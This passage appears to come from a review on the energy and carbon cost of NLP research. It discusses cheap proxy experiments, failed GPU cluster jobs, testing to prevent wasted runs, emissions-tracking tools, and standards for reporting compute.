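Here η is the learning rate, g measures how well a step on the training data also lowers the loss on the test data, and h measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and h = 20, and dataset B has g = 0.8 and h = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.009 and B by 0.0075, so A looks better. At 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.0275, so B looks better.

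With a very low learning rate, the second term almost disappears and the ranking depends mainly on g. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, comparing small models with billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rate of 0.0003, the two rankings differed greatly. At 0.00001, their rank correlation was above 0.95 (1 would mean identical order). Lowering the learning rate requires no extra runs. It produces a poor small model, but that model only has to rank the datasets. It remains unclear how well the method works for models much larger than a billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

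### Reusing trained models

Checking these shortcuts takes a lot of computation, because someone has to train the large models too. DataDecide took about 820,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final runs of Olmo 3. Magnusson and colleagues released all the models and data, including more than 30,000 training checkpoints, so other researchers can try a new test or prediction method without training anything large.

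Fine-tuning a released model saves even more when the research question is not about pretraining. In the final runs of Olmo 3, pretraining took about 60 times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning. The saving shrinks if a team fine-tunes many times. *Show Your Work* cites researchers who reported the best of 20 or 100 random starts to match BERT's published results. Researchers also cannot use a released model to learn how different pretraining data would have changed the results, unless its developers also trained and released models on that data.

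### When a cheap experiment costs more later

The smallest trial may not lead to the lowest total energy use. Suppose a full run uses 100 units of energy, and the team has to repeat it if a small trial picked the wrong option. A trial that uses 2 units and is right 80 percent of the time gives an expected total of 2 + 100 + 20 = 122 units, while one that uses 10 units and is right 95 percent of the time gives 10 + 100 + 5 = 115. In practice, a team may never discover the mistake. It then keeps a worse model, and other groups may build on the wrong conclusion.

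This seems to have happened with scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, the earlier advice led developers to train several large language models, including GPT-3, on too little text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that distort results most in small models, including how thoroughly the hyperparameters were tuned at each size. Tuning the small models more carefully would probably have used very little energy compared with training GPT-3.

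## How much wasted computation tests could prevent

Running smaller and fewer experiments reduces the energy that sound research needs, while tests can reduce the energy wasted on runs that crash or give wrong results because of mistakes in the code. Cluster operators have measured how much computing time crashed jobs use. The energy that testing saves is harder to measure because cluster logs record a job with a silent bug as successful, so estimates depend partly on assumptions.

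### Causes of lost runs

A run can end without a useful result for several reasons. The code may crash or contain a silent bug, or a chip or network cable may fail. Training may diverge, meaning the loss grows out of control or stops being a valid number. The run may also work correctly but show that the idea being tested does not help.

Unit tests can prevent only silent bugs and crashes caused by code errors. A negative result from correct code is a finding, so the energy used to get it is not wasted. Divergence is a borderline case. *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2020) describes a run at Microsoft that diverged long after training had begun. The developer blamed a faulty pretrained model, and said that a high learning rate or bad data could have the same effect. A check on the data might catch some of these failures, but a unit test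 would not show that a learning rate is too high for a particular model.

Tests can limit the work lost to hardware faults, though not prevent the faults, by checking that a run's saved state reloads correctly. If a run saves its state every hour and that state reloads, a fault loses an average of half an hour of work, or 400 GPU-hours on 800 GPUs. If the state does not reload, the team loses everything since the start.

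### Failed jobs on shared clusters

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examined 96,260 jobs that ran over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a Microsoft system for training neural networks.

| Outcome | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 69.3% | 44.5% |
| Stopped by the user | 13.5% | 37.7% |
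| Failed | 17.2% | 17.8% |

More than half of the GPU time went to jobs that did not complete, but much of that time may have been useful. People stop a job when they notice a bug or when another setting already looks better, and the study does not separate these reasons.

Jeon and colleagues used more than 230 rules to identify the causes of failures from the logs. Syntax errors caused 1,132 failures but accounted for only 0.26 percent of the GPU time that failed attempts used, because half of them stopped the program within 35 seconds. Unreadable input accounted for 24 percent of that time, errors such as mismatched software versions for 17 percent, and problems with storage, communication between processes and scheduling for about 38 percent.

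That leaves at most 62 percent for errors that tests might catch. If the same split applies to the failed jobs in the table, jobs with those errors used at most 11 percent of the cluster's GPU time. The true figure is probably lower, since some unreadable input came from corrupted files.

Philly also restarted failed jobs automatically, which helps after a network fault but not after a coding error. The average job with one of the common errors failed 2.3 times. One engineer submitted a series of jobs that all ran out of memory for the same reason.

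*Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that failed jobs took 9.3 percent of GPU time at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and over a third on Philly. The Philly figure conflicts with the 17.8 percent that Jeon and colleagues report, and is closer to their figure for jobs that users stopped.

A failure can waste more computation when the job is a large language model, because one run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips and a single fault can stop all of them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that about 40 percent of jobs failed on two clusters used mainly for such models. Adding up the causes in the study's list of failures gives the following shares.

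| Cause | Share of failures | Share of GPU time used before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as chips and networks | 11% | 82% |
| Framework, such as wrong array shapes or too little memory | 16% | 15% |
| Scripts, such as missing files or wrong data types | 73% | 3% |

Faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs, stopped 54 jobs after an average of about 9,800 GPU-hours each. Type errors, which occur when code applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, stopped 620 jobs after an average of 1.6 GPU-hours. These figures count all GPU time from a job's start to its failure, so they overstate the loss when a job could resume from a saved state. This probably applies most to infrastructure faults, which mainly affect long pretraining runs.

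The largest runs are even more exposed to hardware faults. *L4* (2025), a study of failures in large training runs, reports that Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. If all those chips are idle for an hour, the run loses 16,384 GPU-hours, over 130 times what Strubell and colleagues needed to train their sentence-analysis model once. *L4* also found that 74.1 percent of failures occurred during the repeated training steps rather than in preparation or start-up. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covered two and a half years and counted 4,322 jobs on A100 and H100 chips that failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the GPU errors caused the failures.

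Tests of research code seem likely to save a larger share of the energy in small and medium-sized projects than in the final run of a very large model. A laboratory that trains on thousands of chips probably gains more from saving the model's state often and replacing faulty hardware quickly.

### Crashes late in a run

A crash in the first minute wastes little computation, but a program can run correctly for days before it reaches a faulty line. Zhang and colleagues studied 4,960 Philly jobs that failed over three weeks in October 2018 because of errors in code or scripts. They excluded hardware faults and jobs that finished with wrong results. Of the failures, 48 percent came from the interaction between the program and the cluster's environment, most often because a file path from the developer's computer did not exist on the cluster.

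The team looked more closely at a random sample of 400 failures. Crashes during start-up accounted for 30.8 percent of them but only 0.9 percent of the GPU time. Crashes during the final evaluation of the model accounted for 24 percent of the failures and 81 percent of the GPU time. The average evaluation crash therefore came after about 115 times as much GPU time as the average start-up crash.

In one case, a job ran on four P100 GPUs for 40 hours and then stopped because the path to its test images was wrong. It had used about 43 kWh, excluding cooling, based on the 271 W that Patterson and colleagues measured for a P100. In another case, a language program was supposed to compare several candidate sentences, but its developer had set the number of candidates to zero. The program crashed only when the evaluation code tried to select the best one.

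Some of this energy was not wasted. If a program saves the trained model before it crashes, the developer can correct the path and repeat only the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues counted each job's total GPU time and did not report how many models had been saved, so 81 percent is an upper limit on the share that developers had to repeat.

Late crashes are fairly easy to prevent, since running the whole process on a few examples reaches the evaluation code within minutes. Developers often leave that code out of their tests. Four of the six developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed paid too little attention to validation and evaluation when testing, and might stop once the program had saved its first model. Another common obstacle was that the developers' own computers differed from the cluster. Jeon and colleagues planned to address this with a pool of cheaper machines that would run the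 first training step of each job before it reached the main cluster. They expected even a single GPU to expose many errors in jobs meant for several.

### Bugs that users report

Bug reports cover wrong results as well as crashes, while cluster logs show only crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained NLP Models* (Pan, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) classified 984 bugs reported on the project pages of 11 language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of these, 68.3 percent crashed the program, 16.0 percent made it behave incorrectly, 8.1 percent made the model perform badly and 6.4 percent exhausted the memory. In one report, a model that a developer had trained to translate Spanish into English produced Arabic when given short sentences.

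These percentages cover only reported bugs, and a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong score, so the true share of silent bugs is probably higher. The percentages are also a poor guide to wasted energy. Suppose 68 bugs each crash a program after five minutes, and 16 silent bugs each spoil a 50-hour run on the same hardware. The crashes waste less than 6 hours in total, while the silent bugs waste 800.

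Even that comparison may understate the difference, because anyone who finds a silent bug has to repeat every run it affected, which roughly doubles the energy those experiments take.

Small tests can't catch every bug. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which divide the work of training among many GPUs. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behaviour and failed installations. One DeepSpeed error appeared only when a user trained a large model on eight A100s with 1,024 GB of main memory. Another user tried to reproduce it on weaker hardware, but the program hung for an hour without reaching the error. Yu and colleagues suggest that frameworks should be able to simulate several machines on one, so that developers can find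 more of these bugs with fewer machines.

Bugs can also waste energy without changing the result. Colossal-AI set the default size of a block of data that machines exchange during training to 12 terabytes, which slowed the program until its developers changed it to 12 megabytes. A test that checks only the output would miss such an error. Fixes are often simple once someone has found the cause, and 48 percent of the fixes in the study changed ten lines of code or fewer.

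### When a test saves energy

A test saves energy on average if:

chance of a bug × chance that the test catches it × energy lost otherwise > energy of the test

The sentence-analysis project of Strubell and colleagues used about 240,000 GPU-hours in 4,789 jobs, or roughly 50 GPU-hours per job. Running a one-minute test on one GPU before every job would have taken 80 GPU-hours in total. On average, such a test saves as much computation as it uses if it has a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing a wasted 50-GPU-hour run.

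The team did not report how much computation bugs had wasted. Suppose bugs wasted 5 percent of the project's total, or 12,000 GPU-hours. This is purely an assumption, but not an extreme one. The project used that much in less than nine days, so one silent bug in code that all the jobs shared could have wasted it if nobody noticed for that long. It would take 720,000 crashes, each after one minute on one GPU, to waste the same amount.

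The saving depends on how many bugs the tests catch. Gwardys' library caught 78 percent of the bugs Gwardys inserted, but could have caught only 6 of 27 real bugs (22 percent).

| Share of void computation that tests prevent | GPU-hours saved | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2,640 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6,000 | 2.5% |
| 78% | 9,360 | 3.9% |

Running the tests would reduce each saving by 80 GPU-hours. The table also treats a share of bugs as a share of computation, although a few bugs may cause most of the waste. The savings are proportional to the share of computation assumed void, which is 5 percent here. If 20 percent had been void, tests would have saved between 4 and 16 percent of the project's computation.

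At 5 percent, the saving is worthwhile but modest, between 900 and 3,200 kWh and between 0.4 and 1.4 tons of CO2e. Stopping jobs earlier might save more. Among about 2,500 jobs with loss records, Jeon and colleagues found that completed jobs spent an average of 62 percent of their GPU time reducing the training loss by the last 0.1 percent. Some of that training may have improved the models in ways the loss does not show, but in many cases stopping earlier would probably have done the models little harm.

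Longer tests are harder to justify for a single run. A memorisation test that takes 5 percent of a run's energy and catches 22 percent of bugs, as in Gwardys' experiment, saves energy only when the chance of a bug in that run is above 23 percent. But a team about to start 24 runs with the same code needs the test only once, so a chance of about 1 percent is enough. It makes sense to run quick tests before every job and longer ones after each substantial change to the code.

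The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write tests. In the example, the electricity saved would have cost between about $110 and $385, which would not pay for many hours of a programmer's work. For a group that already owns its machines, energy alone is therefore a weak financial reason to write tests, though tests also make the group's results more reliable. A group renting cloud machines would have saved between $1,100 and $13,700 in rental.

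### Evidence from researchers' own accounts

Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off from experience in *Green Recommender Systems*. They write that researchers working on recommender systems, programs that suggest products or films, often repeat experiments unnecessarily because a bug produced faulty results or the program crashed. They suspect that researchers accept this because repeating an experiment seems to take less of their time than writing the checks that would prevent it.

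The team estimated that running all the experiments for a typical 2023 paper once, without errors, takes 151 kWh. They then asked experienced developers how much energy a whole project uses. The median answer was 40 times as much, or about 6,000 kWh, but answers ranged from 5 to 300 times. The developers answered from memory, and their estimates include exploratory runs, ablations and idle machines as well as bugs, so they don't isolate the energy that tests would save. Wegmeth and colleagues recommend writing tests before the code they check, but did not measure the effect.

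The 82.2 percent development share for Olmo 3 has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues do isolate coding errors, but only those that crash the program. A direct measurement would compare how much electricity similar projects use to reach a correct result with and without tests, ideally with the tests assigned at random.

Even a measured saving in GPU-hours might not reduce electricity use. On a busy cluster, the scheduler gives free chips to the next job in the queue. In one large group of Philly users, a quarter of the jobs that needed more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, so other work was often waiting. Total energy use would then stay about the same, but more of it would go to valid experiments. If the chips sit idle instead, they still draw power. On a server like the one at Brookhaven, avoiding an hour of training would save about three-quarters of the electricity that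 hour would have used. A team may also use the time for experiments it could not otherwise have run, a small case of the rebound effect. This would not reduce emissions, but it would help the poorly funded groups that Green AI also aims to support.

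## What researchers should report, and how many do

Records of every run would show how much computation goes into bugs, tuning and failed ideas, but few projects publish these records. Researchers who report resource use choose different measures, including arithmetic operations, GPU-hours, energy, carbon and money, and the choice of measure can change which of two methods looks more efficient.

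### Operations, hours, energy, carbon or money

In *Green AI*, Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting FLOPs because the count does not depend on hardware or location. A training run finishes sooner on a newer chip and emits less carbon on a cleaner grid, but the number of operations stays the same. A student with old GPUs in a coal-burning region can therefore fairly compare a method with a large company's. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the count leaves out memory use and communication between components.

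Patterson and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that FLOP counts, which measure arithmetic operations, leave out memory access. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), roughly 6,000 times the 0.21 picojoules needed for a 16-bit operation. Suppose one program performs a billion operations and fetches a million numbers. It uses 0.21 millijoules for arithmetic and 1.3 for memory, or 1.51 in total. A second program performs 2.4 billion operations but fetches only half a million numbers. It uses 0.50 millijoules for arithmetic and 0.65 for memory, or 1.15 in total, so it needs 24 percent less energy despite performing 2.4 times the FLOPs. Similarly, one automated search found models that ran faster in practice despite needing 2.4 times as many operations.

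The Evolved Transformer is a milder example of the mismatch between FLOPs and energy. It needs 36 percent fewer FLOPs than Transformer (big), but in Patterson and colleagues' measurements from one data centre, it used only 16 percent less energy on P100 GPUs and 25 percent less on TPUs. Energy per operation also varies between systems, and training GPT-3 used about twice as much as training Google's chatbot Meena.

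Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that common measures of efficiency can contradict one another. A model that uses the same layer repeatedly has few parameters but needs as much arithmetic as an ordinary model of the same depth. A sparse model has many parameters but needs much less arithmetic than their number suggests. Two models with equal FLOPs can run at different speeds if the chip can do more of one model's work in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together, which makes it harder for authors to report only the most flattering one.

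| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | How much arithmetic does the method need? | Leaves out memory traffic and idle chips |
| GPU-hours | Could another group repeat the work on similar machines? | An hour means different things on different chips |
| Energy | How much electricity did the experiments use? | Depends on the hardware and on what the meter covers |
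| Carbon | How much did the experiments emit? | Changes with the grid and with clean-energy contracts |
| Money | Who can afford the research? | Prices change and customers get different discounts |

Carbon is a poor measure for comparing methods, although it is the one the public cares about most. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed using between 570 and 760 MWh to train its model and emitting between 2 and 300 tons. The highest carbon figure is 150 times the lowest, compared with 1.3 times for energy, presumably because the company was unsure which electricity supply to count. For a paper about a method, GPU-hours, chip type and location seem the most useful minimum to report, because readers can estimate energy and carbon from them. Measured energy is better still, especially when chips are often idle.

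### Tracking tools and their errors

The ML Emissions Calculator and Green Algorithms are web pages. The user enters the hardware, running time and location, and the page combines them with stored values for power and carbon intensity. Other tools are libraries that a programmer adds to the experiment's code, such as experiment-impact-tracker and CodeCarbon, which had nearly 2 million downloads by late 2025. These read the power sensors in the processors at short intervals and add up the results:

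energy = Σ power × length of interval

Power readings of 300, 320 and 100 W at 15-second intervals give 10,800 joules, or 3 watt-hours. The Carbontracker library can measure the energy used at the start of a run and predict the total, so a researcher can cancel the run early if it would use too much.

*Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven tools. It notes that the web pages need no programming but give only an overall figure, while most of the libraries can separate the phases of a project. A web page can also be used after the project has ended, whereas a library records only the runs that include it, so early trials and quick tests may go uncounted.

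In 2021, Patterson and colleagues checked these two web calculators against their own figures. On average, the ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 8 percent too low and Green Algorithms' were 48 percent too high, but the errors for some models were much larger. An author who enters everything correctly could still report about half or more than twice the true emissions.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested newer versions against an ordinary plug-in power meter, read before and after each experiment. The experiments ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models but consistently underestimated energy use by 20 to 30 percent, because it cannot measure the power supply, the cooling or other parts of the machine.

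The ML Emissions Calculator's method assumes constant power, here 300 W, and its estimates ranged from 40 percent too low to 40 percent too high. It overstated the energy used by small models and understated that used by large ones. The workstation drew 534 W with the largest model. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 W, so part of the error came from the stored 300 W value rather than from the assumption of constant power.

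Fischer tested only the use of finished models, on a single machine. For training, the best comparison is in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), which compares software readings with those of a power meter during the training of image classifiers. The software readings for complete runs correlated well with the meter's, although NVIDIA's standard monitoring command always read low. Consistently low readings do little harm when a researcher compares two methods on one machine, but they matter much more for a project's total or a comparison between laboratories.

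When CodeCarbon cannot read a sensor, it assumes that the processor draws half its rated power, as Eimler, Erle and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*. This estimate is too low for a chip under heavy load and too high for one that is mostly idle.

Shared clusters cause larger errors. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes an attempt to measure training energy from the server's own power supply. On a server with other users, the reading was about 11 times the job's energy. On a server reserved for the job, it was 3.9 times the GPU's own reading, because it included seven idle GPUs, the host processor and the fans. If a researcher has to reserve a whole server to use one GPU, the whole-server figure is arguably the right one, since nobody else could use the other seven GPUs. CodeCarbon can also overstate energy on shared machines. *Comparing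 energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) reports that the tool cannot separate one user's processor cores from another's.

A standard correction would not remove all of these errors. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tried to predict a whole system's energy from GPU readings alone while 12 language models answered prompts. The average error for each model was between 28.5 and 44.2 percent. Authors can at least name the tool and state which parts of the machine it measured. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026), for example, tracked energy with CodeCarbon and also calculated it with Green Algorithms. It reported the Green Algorithms figure for the whole project, citing evidence that this tool comes closer to power meter readings, and stated the PUE it used.

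### What conferences and the law require

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. One of the 16 questions in the 2025 version is whether the paper gives enough information about the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment. The guidelines tell authors to give the compute for individual runs, estimate the total, and disclose whether the full project needed more than the paper reports, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments". For the last item, authors can say that the project needed more without saying how much. They may also answer "no" to a question if they explain why. None of the questions is about energy or emissions.

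ACL Rolling Review's checklist for responsible NLP research comes closer to the price tag that Schwartz and colleagues proposed. Authors have to say whether they reported the number of parameters, the total computational budget (in GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. Another question covers the hyperparameter search and the best values found. A "total" budget should include failed runs, but the question does not mention them, so an author could reasonably report only the compute used for the published experiments.

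The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, as Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers that do not know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used.

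Researchers will probably learn little from the law, because developers give this document to regulators on request and do not have to publish it. The act exempts openly released models from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk, and it does not cover models developed solely for scientific research, so most experiments in NLP papers fall outside it. It also refers to the energy of "the model" and does not separately mention the experiments that came before the final run.

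### How many disclose

Henderson and colleagues, who developed experiment-impact-tracker, sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and found that one measured energy in some way and none reported carbon emissions. In McGinness and colleagues' survey of NeurIPS 2025, the share of papers reporting environmental impact was still about 1 percent, while 40 percent reported computational cost. The NeurIPS checklist covers computing but not emissions, so the difference is weak evidence that the checklist works. Authors also have other reasons to describe their hardware, such as helping readers reproduce the results.

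Developers of well-known models disclosed more about their environmental impact for some years, then less. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. They classed disclosure as direct if the developers published energy or emissions figures, and indirect if they released the model or enough data on training compute for outsiders to estimate those figures. Between 2010 and 2018, 17 percent of models had indirect disclosure and none had direct. Direct disclosure peaked at 10 percent in 2022, then fell sharply as more models became commercial products. By early 2025, most new models again had neither kind.

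Developers disclose the least environmental information about the most heavily used models. Luccioni and colleagues examined the 20 most popular language models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, and three others had indirect disclosure. Models with neither handled 84 percent of the text. Even directly disclosed figures can be rough, because the category includes estimates based on rated power and national average carbon intensity.

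Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, added a field for emissions to its model descriptions in 2022. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 0.2 percent of repositories have it filled in. This percentage somewhat overstates the lack of reporting, because many of the site's two million entries are copies or converted versions that involved no new training. Wang and colleagues estimated emissions for the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads, using disclosed figures where they existed and otherwise extrapolating from better-documented models. Their total is about 60,000 tons of CO2e, or an average of 11 tons per model. Because so few emissions are disclosed, the total has an uncertainty of plus or minus 24,000 tons, or 40 percent.

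Large companies have also become less open in general. Wan and colleagues score developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including the computing, energy and emissions involved. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some developers did withdraw information. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy and emissions even though it was among the top three scorers. When announcing the results, the team said that 10 of the 13 companies had disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

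### Objections to reporting

Measuring and reporting take time, and a large company can spare that time more easily than a student. Raza and colleagues accept the concern and reply that reporting should stay voluntary and that rough estimates are good enough. For a group with its own cluster, the work is small, because the software that schedules jobs normally records how long each one ran and on how many GPUs. Suppose the records for a project add up to 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With the values that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3, the calculation is:

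6,000 hours × 0.6 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 7,500 kWh

7,500 kWh × 0.332 kg per kWh ≈ 2,500 kg CO2e

This takes a few minutes and includes failed runs automatically. Morrison and colleagues cite their own report on Olmo 3, which has many stages and four models, as proof that detailed reporting is practical. But they work at an institute that publishes nearly everything, and they could get data directly from the cluster's operator and its power company. Researchers who use a model only through a company's online service lack that access and can report little beyond token counts.

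Companies also treat computing figures as trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited the "competitive landscape" as one reason for withholding details of the hardware and training compute. The concern is partly justified, because energy figures can reveal how much computation a model took. A competitor who knew the energy used in GPT-3's final run, the power per chip (330 W), the PUE (1.10) and the typical speed of a V100 in such work could calculate the number of FLOPs almost exactly. But a company could publish its total yearly energy use for research, which would reveal much less about any one model. The concern also doesn't apply to academic papers whose authors already describe the model and its training in full.

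Nobody outside a project can check how many runs it took. Patterson and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, arguing that companies reported computer benchmarks more honestly once they had to publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests. They thought a similar requirement could work for a final training run but not for the trials before it. They suggested that researchers might instead develop a rule of thumb for estimating the total from the final run, and cited one automated search in which exploration used about as much energy as the final training.

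Later evidence counts against a general rule, since published ratios of total to final training cost range from 1.3 to 2,000. Morrison and colleagues propose that each developer report its own multiplier, such as "development cost was N times the final training cost". This is a small request, and it reveals neither the size of the model nor the total compute. Authors would have to define the multiplier carefully, though, because readers could easily confuse the figure for development with the figure for the total. For Olmo 3, development took 4.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, and the total was 5.6 times as many. Both figures leave out data generation.

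A multiplier is as hard to verify as any other claim about preliminary runs. Raza and colleagues answer that imperfect reports are better than none, and that estimates from hardware and running time make large understatements easier to spot. This seems right for honest mistakes, but it would not expose an author who left out half the trials. Authors have little reason to do this while conferences do not reward low figures. If reviewers began to favour projects that use less compute, as Green AI proposes, authors would have more reason to underreport, and conferences might need to see job records for the papers that used the most compute.

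Raza and colleagues also consider the objection that data centres use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so attention should go to transport or heavy industry instead. They reply that AI's share is growing quickly and that its effects on local water supplies can be severe. The sector's small share is a good reason not to demand laboratory-grade measurement from every author, but authors should still report GPU-hours, which takes only one line.

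### Proposals for a standard metric

Three proposals from 2026 would combine cost and performance in a standard form. The simplest comes from Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, who want authors to plot each model's performance against its carbon emissions. The best choices are then the models that no other model beats on both. For cases that need a single ranking, they propose a score:

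score = α × P + (1 − α) × (1 − C)

P is performance and C is carbon, both rescaled so that the lowest value among the compared models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α is normally 0.5. Santosh and colleagues tested the method on image classification and found that the larger models often produced several times the emissions for little gain in accuracy.

Because of the rescaling, the score depends on which other models are in the comparison, a problem the plot does not have. Suppose model X is 90 percent accurate and emits 10 kg, and model Y is 88 percent accurate and emits 4 kg. Compared only with each other, both score 0.5. Adding a third model with 91 percent accuracy and emissions of 100 kg raises X to 0.80 and leaves Y at 0.5. Adding one with 60 percent accuracy and emissions of 2 kg instead raises Y to 0.84 and leaves X at 0.5. Authors could therefore change the winner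 by choosing which other models to include.

McGinness and colleagues propose a number, k, for how efficiently a model learns. They describe accuracy during training with a curve:

A = A(max) × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the environmental impact so far, for example in grams of CO2; A(max) is the accuracy the model approaches; and t₀ shifts the curve to fit the start of training. A higher k means the model gets close to its maximum accuracy while emitting less carbon. Earlier metrics divided accuracy by emissions, which favoured models whose training had stopped too soon.

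Authors would have to report k together with A(max), because a weak model can have a high k. If t₀ is zero, a model that approaches 90 percent with k = 0.02 per gram reaches 78 percent after 100 grams, while a model that approaches 60 percent with k = 0.05 reaches just under 60. McGinness and colleagues tried k on only six small models and three easy tasks, where another type of curve usually fitted better. They concede that carbon-based metrics may unfairly penalise researchers with dirtier grids or older hardware. k also describes only one training run, so it does not account for the number of trials.

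One suggested method for papers that use existing language models is to multiply twice the number of active parameters by the number of tokens to get FLOPs, then convert to carbon at a fixed rate. The rate comes from NVIDIA's specifications, which describe chips working at full speed. Olmo 3 suggests that this method can greatly underestimate energy use. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it gives about 0.0095 kWh per million tokens, while the records from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning imply 4.6 kWh, nearly 500 times as much. That may be an extreme case, because the answers were long, some of the generated text may not have reached the training step, and the higher figure includes energy used by the rest of the server and the building. But chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, which a count of FLOPs leaves out.

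*Hugging Carbon* proposes dividing a model's training emissions by its FLOPs. This ratio is useful for comparing data centres and chips, but it doesn't measure whether the training was worthwhile, because a team that runs the same experiment ten times has the same emissions per FLOP as a team that runs it once.

### Counting derived models

None of these metrics covers the changes other people make to a model after its release. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another or store it at lower precision, and each version has a small environmental footprint by itself. Raza and colleagues argue that the total can exceed the footprint of the original model and that nobody is tracking it. They propose a short standard record for each version, listing the hardware, training time, estimation method, water use, location or carbon intensity, and the model it came from. Hugging Face or a similar site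 could then add up the records for a family of models.

Their main example does not support the claim about size. They cite 146 documented versions of Llama 3, assume that each took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and estimate the total at half to three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But 146 versions at 500 GPU-hours each come to 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of the original. Reaching half would take 7,700 versions at that maximum. There may well be that many undocumented versions, and the proposal is meant to find out.

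Raza and colleagues also estimate that such records could prevent 15 to 30 percent of redundant computation, or 30 to 50 percent if checking them became a habit, because people would find an existing version before making their own. These figures are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. The records would save energy by making earlier work easier to find, whereas the usual case for reporting relies on authors feeling responsible for their emissions.

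### Whether reporting changes behaviour

McGinness and colleagues' comparison with a food diary assumes that people who record their emissions will reduce them. There is almost no direct evidence of this in AI research. Patterson and colleagues offer one anecdote, in which some coworkers at Google read early drafts of the 2021 paper and then moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with a smaller carbon footprint. They could do this easily because Google had several sites and already knew the carbon intensity of each. A university group with one cluster could not have done the same.

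The transparency index provides better evidence on the narrower question of whether asking companies for information leads them to disclose it. In 2024, the team began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of that gain disappeared the next year. Public scoring can evidently lead companies to reveal more, but the effect may not last unless a rule requires disclosure, and disclosing energy use does not necessarily reduce it.

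Research on other industries is mixed on whether environmental disclosure changes companies' behaviour. Raza and colleagues cite one study in which public disclosure could do so without regulation, and others in which voluntary programmes had little effect on emissions and mainly improved companies' reputations. Companies in those programmes had customers and investors who might react to the figures. An NLP researcher's closest equivalent is a peer reviewer, and neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL Rolling Review checklist includes an instruction for reviewers to prefer whichever of two similar papers used less compute.
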